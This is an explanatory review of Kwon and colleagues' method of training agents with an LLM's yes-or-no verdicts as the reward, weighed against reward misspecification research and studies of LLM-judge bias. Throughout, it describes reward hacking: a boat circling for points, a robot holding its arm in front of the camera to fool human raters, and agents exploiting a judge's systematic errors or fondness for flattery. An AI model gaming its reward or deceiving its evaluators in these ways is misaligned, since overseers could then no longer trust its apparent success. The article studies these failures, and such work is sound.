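# Minae Kwon's language-model rewards and the problem of reward specification

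## The reward specification problem and Kwon's method

Minae Kwon is an AI researcher who proposed a way to train AI systems from instructions in ordinary language. The user describes the behaviour they want, and a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue any text it is given, turns the description into the score used for training. Kwon presented the method with Sang Michael Xie, Kalesha Bullard and Dorsa Sadigh in *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The method became a main contribution of Kwon's dissertation, *Scaling human feedback* (2023). Kwon did this work as a PhD student at Stanford University, advised by Sadigh, and later joined the AI company Anthropic, according to the alumni list on the *People* page of Sadigh's lab, Stanford ILIAD.

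The proposal belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error. The system, called the agent, acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated negotiation, and receives a number, called the reward, for what it does. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward over time. The policy is what the agent has learned to do in each situation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The designer writes that reward function, but the robot learns how to move its arm through training.

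An agent's behavior depends heavily on its reward function, but people can rarely write down exactly what they want in a form that a computer can evaluate. Instead, they use a proxy reward that is easier to measure. Researchers call a mismatch between the proxy and what the person wants reward misspecification. Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is when an agent scores well on the proxy but fails to do what the person wants.

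The best-known case is an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The researchers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with a good race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to catch them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, yet its score averaged 20 percent higher than that of human players.

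The game score was the proxy reward, and circling in the lagoon was the policy the boat learned. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute such behaviour to the task specification, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They conclude that a better algorithm can do worse, because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. The specification includes the course as well as the scoring rule. Dharna and colleagues think it unlikely that the boat would have learned to circle forever on a track with no lagoon, or with the targets in slightly different places. A designer could check every line of the scoring rule and still miss the problem, because it appears only when the rule is applied to that particular course.

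*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) puts the distinction into symbols. Let R\* be the true reward, which nobody can consult directly, and R̂ the proxy. For an action a in a state s, the gap between them is

Δ(s, a) = R̂(s, a) − R\*(s, a).

By this definition, reward hacking occurs when R̂(s, a) ≫ R\*(s, a) for some state-action pair (s, a), meaning that the proxy reward is far higher than the true reward. Another lap of the lagoon is an example. The definition is slightly too broad, because an over-rewarded action does no harm if the agent never finds it. The paper's measure of misalignment accounts for this by averaging the size of the gap over the states and actions that the policy actually visits. A proxy can therefore be right about nearly all possible behaviour and still produce a bad policy, if training leads the agent to behaviour that the proxy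 gets wrong.

OpenAI suggested several remedies at the time. People could demonstrate the task or give feedback on the agent's attempts. More speculatively, a system could learn from many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward for a new one. It would then reward finishing the race, because that is usually the point of a race. OpenAI also warned that a neural network that infers rewards might sometimes assign high rewards that match no reasonable goal. Kwon's method resembles the common-sense proposal, but it uses an LLM's broad knowledge of human language and conduct instead of other games.

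### How the method works

The user writes a short text about the behaviour they want just once, before training. If the behaviour is hard to define, like being a "versatile" negotiator, the text consists of a few examples (few-shot prompting). If it is a well-known concept, a phrase will do (zero-shot prompting).

The training loop then starts with the agent playing an episode (one round of the game or one negotiation), and a small program writes out what happened as text. The software combines four pieces of text into a prompt: a description of the task, the user's examples or description, the written-out episode, and a question asking whether the episode satisfies the user's objective. The LLM answers in words, such as "No", and a parser converts the answer into 1 or 0. The learning algorithm uses that number as the reward to update the agent, which then plays another episode.

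The LLM stays frozen throughout, with no fine-tuning for the task or the user, so its only information about what this user wants is in the prompt. Kwon and colleagues used text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, at temperature 0, which makes the model always pick the most likely next word instead of drawing one at random. A language model in this role is now usually called an LLM judge.

The paper's notation follows the same steps. It starts from the usual formal model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process M = ⟨S, A, p, R, γ⟩. Here S is the set of states, A the set of actions, p the probability of moving from one state to another after an action, R the reward function, and γ a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. Normally R takes a state and an action and returns a real number. Kwon and colleagues leave everything else in place and swap R for the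 LLM with a parser on either side:

reward = g(LLM(ρ)), where ρ joins ρ1, ρ2, ρ3 and ρ4, and ρ3 = f(s, a).

| Symbol | What it is | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| ρ1 | Description of the task | The researchers, once per task |
| ρ2 | Examples or description of the desired behaviour | The user, once before training |
| ρ3 | The episode as text | The parser f |
| ρ4 | Question whether the episode satisfies the objective | The researchers |
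| f | Parser from states and actions to text | The researchers, by hand for each task |
| g | Parser from the LLM's answer to 1 or 0 | The researchers, by hand for each task |

The method changes only R, so it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. Kwon and colleagues used DQN for the two simpler tasks and REINFORCE for the negotiation. DQN estimates how much reward each action will bring, while REINFORCE directly raises the probability of actions that earned reward.

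The table also shows how much manual work remains. The user doesn't have to write a formula, but somebody who knows the task still has to write both parsers. The parser f matters more than it may seem to, because it is the LLM's only source of information about what the agent did. It can report the final state, the last action or the whole episode. The parser g is cruder. In the few-shot tasks it searches the answer for "Yes" or "No", and in the rare cases where it finds neither, training skips the episode. An episode that nearly satisfies the user gets the same reward of 0 as one that comes nowhere close.

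### The three test tasks

To check the LLM's verdicts, Kwon and colleagues wrote an exact rule for most of their experiments and treated it as the user's real preference. The LLM-based training does not use this ground-truth reward, which serves only to check the outcome. Labelling accuracy is how often the LLM's reward agrees with the ground-truth reward during training. Policy accuracy, which the paper calls RL agent accuracy, is how often the trained agent's behaviour satisfies the ground-truth reward.

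The simplest task is the Ultimatum Game. One player, the proposer, receives a sum of money and offers to split it with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, both take their shares, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about the money would accept any offer above zero, but people often refuse offers they consider unfair, giving up money to punish the proposer. The agent in training plays the responder, and each game lasts a single move.

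Suppose a user would refuse any offer under 30 percent of the stake. The proposer offers $2 of a $10 stake, and the agent accepts. The parser f describes this outcome in a sentence. The prompt gives the rules of the game, the user's examples and this sentence, then asks whether the outcome is desirable. Based on the examples, the LLM answers "No". The parser g finds that word and returns a reward of 0. If refusing the same offer earns a reward of 1, training will push the agent towards refusing.

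In Kwon and colleagues' Ultimatum Game prompts, the responder has always refused, and the LLM has to say whether refusing was right. One version of the prompt has ten examples, each followed only by "Yes" or "No". Another has a single example with an explanation: the proposer offered $0.22 out of $10, which is less than $3, so the responder should refuse and the outcome is desirable. The LLM must then judge the refusal of a $0.79 offer. Kwon and colleagues stress that the prompts do not explicitly mention the user's real objective, but the explanation gives a $3 cut-off on a $10 stake, so the 30 percent rule is easy to infer.

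The experiments covered five users. One refuses any offer below 30 percent of the money, and another any offer below 60 percent. Two others refuse unfair offers that would bring them less than a set amount, $10 for one and $100 for the other. The fifth refuses anything except an even split. To reduce the number of queries, the researchers collected the LLM's answers to 50 proposals in batches and reused the stored answers as the reward.

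The second task uses four textbook games for two players: Battle of the Sexes, Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player chooses between two actions, so each game has four possible outcomes. The games are called matrix games because a table gives both players' payoffs for each outcome. The agent in training chooses the actions of both players, and should pick an outcome that fits the user's idea of a good one.

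Kwon and colleagues tested four such ideas, and their version of Chicken shows how the ideas differ. The two players' payoffs are 2 and 2, 1 and 3, 3 and 1, or 0 and 0. The first three outcomes all maximize total welfare, the sum of the payoffs. The same three are Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither player could gain without the other losing. Rawlsian fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, selects the outcome in which the worse-off player does best, which is 2 and 2. Equality requires equal payoffs, so 0 and 0 qualifies as well as 2 and 2. A user who asks for equality presumably does not want both players to get 0, so even a textbook concept can be a loose specification.

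Here the user names the concept without giving examples. The prompt lists the four outcomes as options A to D, asks which of them satisfy the concept, and ends with the start of a definition, which the LLM completes before answering. The prompt contains no episode because the researchers again gathered the answers in batches and trained on the stored labels. They read the answers by hand because the LLM's phrasing varied too much for an automatic parser.

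The third task, DealOrNoDeal, is much longer, with negotiations of up to 100 steps. Two agents, Alice and Bob, divide a set of books, hats and balls. Each knows how many items there are and has private values for them. At each step, an agent makes one of five moves: propose a split, insist on one, agree, disagree, or end the conversation. If their final claims are compatible, each agent scores the value of its own items, up to 10 points; otherwise, both score zero. Alice first learned to imitate people from recorded human negotiations, then trained with reinforcement learning against a fixed Bob.

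In the original version of the task Alice's reward is the points from the deal. Kwon and colleagues replaced it with the LLM's verdict on Alice's negotiating style, of which they tested four:

- Versatile: Alice never makes the same proposal more than once.
- Push-over: Alice gets fewer points than Bob.
- Competitive: Alice gets more points than Bob.
- Stubborn: Alice repeatedly makes the same proposal.

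Instead of these ground-truth rules, the LLM receives three example negotiations, each with a yes-or-no label and a short reason. In one, Alice asks for one book, the hat and all four balls, Bob makes a counter-offer, and Alice repeats her exact request. Bob gives in, and Alice wins 9 points to 0. The label is yes, meaning Alice is stubborn, and the reason given is that she repeated her proposal. As with the $3 in the Ultimatum Game, this reason is almost the rule itself.

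The four styles also require different judgments from the LLM. The written-out episode ends with both players' points, so the LLM only needs to compare two numbers to judge "competitive" or "push-over", but it must compare proposals across the whole negotiation to judge "versatile" or "stubborn". The rules also only approximate the meanings of these words. For example, an Alice who accepts Bob's first offer without proposing anything counts as versatile because she has repeated no proposal.

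## The case for rewards in plain language, and two rival views

Kwon and colleagues start by observing that people recognise a versatile negotiator when they see one, but it isn't obvious how to write a formula for versatility. They imagine an agent that negotiates salaries. A working mother fighting for a livable wage may want it to be stubborn, while a new hire who hopes to get on well with the company may want it to be versatile. Someone writing rewards by hand has to design a new function for each of them, and each new function is another chance for reward hacking.

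The usual alternative is to learn the reward from data. People label many examples of good and bad behaviour, and a model trained on the labels scores new behaviour. Labels cost money, and a user with different aims needs a new set. An LLM has already learned a great deal about how people behave, so Kwon and colleagues expect it to need only a phrase or a few examples per user.

### What hand-written rewards cost

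Research on self-driving cars shows how badly specialists can do at specifying rewards. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and studied ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward in two hypothetical cases, one where the car drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination, and one where it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score.

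Knox and colleagues then asked how much risk each function tolerates. Let G be the total reward for a trip and p the probability of arriving safely. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

G(parked) = p · G(arrival) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

Suppose arriving is worth 100, parking 0 and crashing −100. Then p is 0.5, so training on this reward favours driving over parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than half its trips. Knox and colleagues converted p into kilometres per collision and compared the results with estimates for human drivers. None of the nine functions demanded safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Even the strictest one favoured driving over parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as such a teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

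Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error, adjusting the function until the agent behaved acceptably. The parked-car test helps Kwon's case in another way, because nobody needs a formula to see that parking is better than crashing. Judging behaviour is often easier than writing a rule for it. But a good trip also involves speed, comfort, fuel, the law and other road users. If a prompt just asks whether the car drove well, the LLM still has to weigh these against each other.

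Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people design rewards for a much simpler task. The agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gets thirsty at random, can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry, and 0 otherwise, would have been correct, and every available algorithm could learn from it. But 53 percent submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water.

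One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only, and 1 for neither. These numbers are a reasonable ranking of how pleasant the four conditions are, but an agent rewarded with them does best by standing at the water and drinking forever. Booth and colleagues found that 83 percent of the participants, like this one, rated each condition by itself without adding up what the agent would collect over time. Kwon's method avoids this mistake in the negotiation task because the LLM scores the whole negotiation once, so Alice has no small rewards to accumulate along the way.

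The participants were mostly graduate students, and seven were undergraduates, so engineers with long experience might do better. But such engineers seem to work in much the same way. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Trial and error did not reliably improve the result. Booth and colleagues found that, of 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a function that did clearly better than their final choice under at least one standard algorithm.

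A flawed reward does not always produce bad behaviour. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, mainly varying the size of the neural network, and scored the agents by the true reward. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned less true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden.

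In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, so the average speed rose, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck. In most of the settings, the proxy and true reward were positively correlated, so a designer who checked whether the two usually agree would have found nothing wrong. Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often engineers make such mistakes.

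### Limits of the argument for language

Kwon and colleagues name several limits of their method. They did not know how much prompt engineering an LLM would need to reliably infer what a user wants. Their user study was a pilot with ten people, and they planned a larger one. The LLM received only text, and they suggested using models that also accept images. It also gave only yes-or-no rewards, which they hoped to refine using the probabilities the LLM assigns to each word.

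Kwon and her coauthors do not list the possibility that an agent learns to exploit the LLM. They treat reward hacking as a fault of the reward functions that people write, and they hope that LLMs will help by making objectives easier to specify. In their results, the example of hacking is an agent that was trained on the exact rule for "competitive" and ended more negotiations without a deal. Yet they also call the LLM a "proxy reward function", and agents can hack proxy rewards.

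The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a broader argument for goals in words in a 2023 essay on what they call language agents. Such an agent keeps its goals, beliefs and plans in text files, and acts on plans that an LLM makes from them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this bypasses reward misspecification, because the goal is a sentence, not a mathematical function. One of their examples is a robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the brick over. A language agent would get the instruction in English, and GPT-4 can recognize that flipping a brick is not a good plan for stacking it. Similarly, an agent told to try to win the boat race would have no reason to circle in the lagoon.

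Only part of this carries over to Kwon's method. Both approaches rely on an LLM's common sense to interpret the goal, which is an advantage over a formula about the height of a brick. But a language agent reads the goal while it acts, and no training pushes it towards a higher score. Kwon's agent never reads the goal and is instead trained on rewards of one or zero, which push it towards whatever earns a one.

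One of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own examples shows why this matters. A robot that learned from human approval was supposed to grasp a ball, but instead it held its arm between the camera and the ball. This fooled the people judging it, even though they knew what grasping means. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also concede that language agents may struggle with tasks that take practice, and suggest adding reinforcement learning for those. That part of the system would need a reward, so it would have the same specification problem.

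### Asking for code instead of verdicts

Other researchers also start from a sentence in ordinary language, but they have the LLM write the reward function as a program. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a goal, such as "push the chair to the marked position", and a description of the simulator in Python. In their example, the program subtracts the distance between the robot's hand and the chair, adds a bonus once the hand is close, and gives −5 if the chair tips too far. Training then runs without the LLM. Afterwards the user can watch a video of the result and ask for changes, and GPT-4 rewrites the program.

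On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, such as opening a cabinet door, the generated programs trained robots at least as well as expert-written rewards did. The feedback step matters because a short instruction can be ambiguous. When asked to make a four-legged robot lie down, GPT-4 wrote a reward that trained the robot to lie the wrong way up. A one-sentence correction fixed this.

Xie and colleagues list efficiency as one advantage of reward programs over using an LLM as the reward model, though they don't mention Kwon's paper. The difference can be very large. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) train a robot for 50 million simulator steps on each candidate reward in their tabletop tasks. If an episode lasted 100 steps, Kwon's method would need half a million LLM verdicts for one such run, while a finished reward program would need none.

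Anyone who knows Python can also read the code, find the −5 for tipping the chair and change it. This helps less than it seems to, since Booth and colleagues' participants could read all four of their own numbers and half the participants still got the task wrong. Code also removes the need for a parser that turns each episode into text, because it reads positions and speeds directly from the simulator. However, an expert still has to write the description of the simulator that Text2Reward needs.

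Lee and colleagues discuss Kwon's paper. They group it with other methods that ask a large pretrained model for a score, and they grant that these methods work without training a separate reward model. They object that the scores are too coarse to teach a robot fine movements, because they don't distinguish between different failures. Part of this criticism concerns methods that measure how similar a video is to a text, which Kwon's method does not do, but Kwon's yes-or-no reward has the same weakness.

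Reward code is weakest at specifying style. Lee and colleagues wanted a humanoid robot to walk up to a package, stand behind it and gently push it to a target. They tried this with Eureka, a 2023 system in which an LLM writes several reward programs, trains an agent on each, and improves the best one using statistics from training. Eureka's robot threw the package, which counted as a successful delivery, and nothing in the statistics distinguished a throw from a push.

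Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, describe a similar problem with gaits. A four-legged robot told to trot may earn a high reward for moving forward by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging the hind ones. When they asked code-writing systems for a canter, Eureka's robot scored under 1 percent on their measure of the correct footfall pattern, but Text2Reward's scored 68 percent.

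Both 2026 papers deal with the problem by having another AI model watch videos of the trained robot and describe what is wrong, so that an LLM can revise the code. This again relies on a model's judgement, but less often. Lee and colleagues' system goes through five rounds of four to eight programs, so its judge compares 20 to 40 trained robots, whereas Kwon's judge scores every episode. Training therefore has far fewer chances to find behaviour that the judge rates too highly.

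The verdicts can still be badly wrong. Sadikoglu and colleagues had three models rate the finished robots. The models gave one rival system's trot an average of 3.94 out of 5, although its accuracy was 0 percent according to the simulator data. They conclude that such ratings alone cannot establish that a robot moves its legs correctly.

These tests all involve robots, and the simulator records the position of every leg. Social judgements are harder to put into code. Some of the people in Kwon's pilot study wanted a "polite" or "considerate" negotiator, and no variable in a simulator measures politeness. A program can count repeated proposals or compare points, as Kwon and colleagues' test rules do. But to judge whether a written message is polite, it would probably have to call an LLM, and the reward would again be an LLM's judgement.

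### The verdict as one more proxy

A more sceptical view is that a better proxy is still a proxy, whether it comes from a person, a program or an LLM. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out how good a proxy would have to be to rule out hacking altogether. They wrote before Kwon's paper and about reward functions in general. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect under the true reward, and J₂(π) the total under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

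J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies where the true reward favours one and the proxy favours the other. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true one.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because a higher proxy score requires cleaning at least one more of the rooms it counts, which makes up for leaving the kitchen dirty. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning only the attic over cleaning the other two rooms.

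Now let the robot act at random, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. The proxy that counts two rooms then fails as well:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the kitchen and nothing else | 0 | 1 |
| Clean the attic half the time and nothing else | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and halves the true one.

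Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens almost always. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, giving every policy the same total. This is because a policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Small changes in the policy's probabilities can shift these frequencies in any direction the environment allows. Unless both rewards rise in exactly the same directions, some small change raises one and lowers the other. Looking only at policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help, because such changes are still possible among them.

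For an LLM judge, this means that one kind of mistake is enough to rank a worse policy above a better one. Suppose the LLM judges every negotiation correctly except for one bad kind, which it accepts. A policy that satisfies the user in 90 percent of negotiations, and otherwise fails in ways the LLM correctly rejects, gets an average reward of 0.9 from both the LLM and the user. A policy that always produces the misjudged kind gets 1 from the LLM and 0 from the user. The proof assumes a finite number of states and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A verdict on a whole negotiation meets the second assumption if the state includes everything said so far, as it does in Kwon and colleagues' formal description.

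Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will be hackable with respect to people's broader values, so a safe reward would have to encode those values too. Supporters of language-based rewards could respond that an LLM contains far more information about those values than any formula does. But Kwon prompts the LLM to judge only whether Alice was stubborn, so the correct answer would be "Yes" even if she stubbornly repeated a bad proposal and left with nothing.

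The theorem proves that a bad change of policy exists, but not that training will find it or that it will harm the user much. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" for this reason. It counts a proxy as hackable even when the proxy overlooks something wonderful that training is very unlikely to produce. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also proved that if the robot can choose only from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. In 2022 they thought developers who took some care had usually avoided reward hacking in practice. They still advised using learned rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and checking the policy before deployment.

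The theorem applies equally to hand-written formulas, generated code and LLM verdicts, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another. It also does not predict harm in any particular case. Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed proxies, and four did no harm in those tests.

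## Does the language model reward what the user meant?

The harm a flawed reward does depends on where it is wrong, so it matters which verdicts the LLM gets right. Kwon and colleagues compared its verdicts with their own ground-truth rules. The table shows the average labelling accuracy, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | LLM | Baseline | What the baseline is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.91 | 0.67 | A small neural network that learns from the same examples |
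| Matrix games | 0.61 | 0.19 | The same LLM without the user's objective |
| DealOrNoDeal | 0.90 | 0.50 | A small neural network that learns from the same examples |

The small network received its examples as numbers and could not use explanations. With ten unexplained examples of the Ultimatum Game, it did about as well as the LLM. With one example and an explanation, the LLM stayed accurate and the network got much worse. When Kwon and colleagues removed the explanation, the LLM's accuracy fell by about 32 points. So the LLM's advantage in this game came largely from the explanation, a single sentence that nearly states the user's rule.

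The matrix-game score is low partly because the marking was strict. The LLM scored 0 on a game if it named even one wrong outcome. Random answers would have scored between 0.08 and 0.17, depending on the concept. On the other hand, Kwon and colleagues tuned the wording of the prompt on Battle of the Sexes, which was also one of the four test games.

The negotiation task is better evidence for the method. Kwon and colleagues kept adding labelled negotiations to the network's original three until it matched the LLM, which took hundreds more, and few people would label that many to train one agent.

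A reward model can look fairly accurate while capturing almost nothing of what the user wants, as long as the agent usually fails. For "versatile", the network was about as accurate as the LLM, but only because it answered "no" 96 percent of the time and Alice failed to be versatile in about 70 percent of the negotiations.

### The pilot study

All these figures measure agreement with rules the researchers wrote. If Alice took Bob's first offer and the LLM said she was not versatile, their rule would count that answer as wrong, though many users would agree with it.

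The pilot study is the only experiment without such a rule. Ten people each chose a negotiating style, either one of the four or one of their own, without knowing how the researchers defined the styles. Each looked at ten sample negotiations, picked three, and said whether Alice showed the style in each and why. Kwon and colleagues put these answers in the prompt and trained an agent, then trained a second agent with the yes and no answers flipped. Participants then rated both agents on ten new negotiations, from 1 (least aligned with their style) to 5 (most aligned). The agent trained with the original answers averaged 3.72, and the one trained with the flipped answers averaged 1.56.

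The result is encouraging because the users wanted quite different things, from "considerate" to "ambitious". But comparing each agent with one trained for the opposite style is a weak test. Someone who asked for a considerate negotiator would probably prefer a mildly accommodating agent to one that had learned to be inconsiderate. The study didn't include an ordinary agent or one trained on the small network's labels for comparison. It shows that three explained examples can steer training roughly toward what a user wants, but how precisely is still unclear. Nor can we tell from the rating of 3.72 whether the shortfall came from the LLM's verdicts or from the training.

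### Errors in Kwon's experiments

Some of the LLM's mistakes can be traced to its definition of Rawlsian fairness. It defined total welfare, equality and Pareto-optimality correctly, but it described Rawlsian fairness as the least a player could get if the other player maximized their own reward. The term refers to the reward of whichever player ends up worse off.

The LLM also did worse when the games looked unfamiliar. Kwon and colleagues scrambled which payoffs went with which actions. In Chicken, for example, the pair of actions that normally gives both players 2 now gave them 3 and 1. The four payoff pairs were unchanged, so there were still right answers, but the LLM's lead over the baseline shrank from 48 points to 36. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the textbook versions were in its training data, in which case part of the original score came from memorization.

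Kwon and colleagues also varied the user's part of the prompt for "stubborn". The original version scored 0.97. The average was 0.91 with synonyms such as "headstrong", "obstinate" and the rare "froward", and 0.93 with different example negotiations. Changing the explanations had the largest effect, lowering the average to 0.79. That is still well above the small network's 0.58, but some of the new explanations were ones the researchers thought a user might plausibly give. Two users who want the same thing could therefore get noticeably different rewards because they explained it differently.

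### Why the pattern of errors matters

An accuracy of 0.90 means that one verdict in ten is wrong, but it doesn't show which ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. The probability of a systematic error also depends on some other feature of the task or the answer, such as a keyword.

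Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, show what random errors do to a yes-or-no reward. Let ρ⁺ be the false-positive rate, the share of bad answers that the judge accepts, and ρ⁻ the share of good answers that it rejects. On average, a bad answer earns ρ⁺ and a good one earns 1 − ρ⁻. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If both error rates are 10 percent, a good negotiation earns 0.9 on average and a bad one 0.1. The training signal is weaker than it should be, but it still rewards good negotiations more than bad ones, and nothing Alice does can cause the mistakes.

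A judge that makes only one kind of mistake can be just as accurate. Suppose it wrongly calls Alice stubborn whenever she uses the "insist" move but insists on something different each time, and a tenth of the negotiations are like this. The judge is again 90 percent accurate, but it gives these bad negotiations a reward of 1 every time, and Alice can choose to negotiate this way.

Kwon's setup is likely to repeat the language model's errors, because it uses a temperature of 0 and stores the model's answers in the two simpler tasks. This does limited damage in the Ultimatum Game, because the agent doesn't choose the offers. In the matrix games, the agent chooses the outcome, so it gets a reward of 1 every time it picks one that the model wrongly approved.

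Running the judge twice wouldn't expose such a mistake. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) notes that a judge which always picks the first of two answers would be perfectly repeatable and as biased as possible.

It also matters whether the judge errs by accepting or by rejecting. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), LLM judges checked feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. If the rates were exactly 96 and 25 percent, a judge would be 89 percent accurate for an agent that succeeds nine times in ten, but only 32 percent accurate for one that fails nine times in ten. Gupta and Joshi also report that LLM judges usually lean towards accepting, though they found an exception that rejected 39 percent of correct answers. This evidence applies directly to Kwon's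 method because its reward is a single "Yes" or "No".

### Which known biases apply

In most research on bias in LLM judges, the judge compares two answers, whereas Kwon's LLM evaluates one episode at a time. This matters for order bias, where the verdict depends on which answer comes first. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost none in five models. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6 percent of the pairs in one dataset when the order changed. The results may differ because Soumik used pairs of identical answers, where a tie is the obvious verdict, while the other test used long answers that differed.

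Neither result is much evidence about a judge that sees only one negotiation. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) is a closer match, because its judges scored single answers and still favoured scores at certain positions in the list of options. Kwon's matrix-game prompt also lists options, and scrambling the payoffs changed which option was correct. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from the order of the options rather than unfamiliarity.

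How much a bias toward length or style matters depends on what the agent can produce. Soumik's judges chose between answers with the same content, and the bias score was the share of choices for one version minus the share for the other. For longer answers, the score ranged from +0.44 (Llama 3.3) to −0.12 (Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly favoured short ones). Formatting had a larger effect. Four of the five models favoured headings and lists over plain prose, with scores between +0.40 and +0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time, while the same four models chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time.

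LLM judges also reward flattery. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers so that they praised the user's question and agreed with everything in it. The LLM judges preferred the flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

Alice has only five coded moves, so she can't flatter anyone or add headings, though she can make a negotiation longer. If Kwon's method trained an agent that writes its own messages, all of these biases could matter, especially for a user who wants a "polite" negotiator. A judge that overrates flattery might well mistake it for politeness. The judges in these studies rated general quality, not a style that a user had explained, so the size of the effect under a prompt like Kwon's is uncertain.

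Self-preference, where judges favour their own output, has been a problem mainly in comparisons. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for it in yes-or-no verdicts on single criteria, much like Kwon's. They used criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. GPT-5's verdicts on code were 97 percent accurate, but when code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from an unrelated model. Most other judges showed a much smaller effect, and on a set of simple writing instructions only two of the twelve judges showed a statistically significant one. This bias could arise when an LLM judges an agent from its own family, but it could hardly have arisen in Kwon's work, because the agents were small networks unrelated to GPT-3.

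### Whose meaning fills a vague prompt

A user can also leave something out. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) give an example of two people who value three goods differently. One division gives each person goods worth 35 to them. Another gives them 45 and 65, the best possible result for the worse-off person. A third gives them 80 and 40, the highest total. A user who asks for a "fair" outcome has not said which of these they want, so the LLM has to decide.

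Hosseini and Khanna asked four models to find the fairest division in problems that people had answered in an earlier study. People often chose to minimize inequality, but the models rarely did unless the equal division had some other attraction, such as leaving nobody envious. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only had to choose from a menu of divisions, however, they consistently favoured equality. Kwon's LLM also judges outcomes it is given, so the menu result is more relevant to her method, and it is encouraging. The difference between the two results also shows that which division a model picks as fair can depend on the form of the question.

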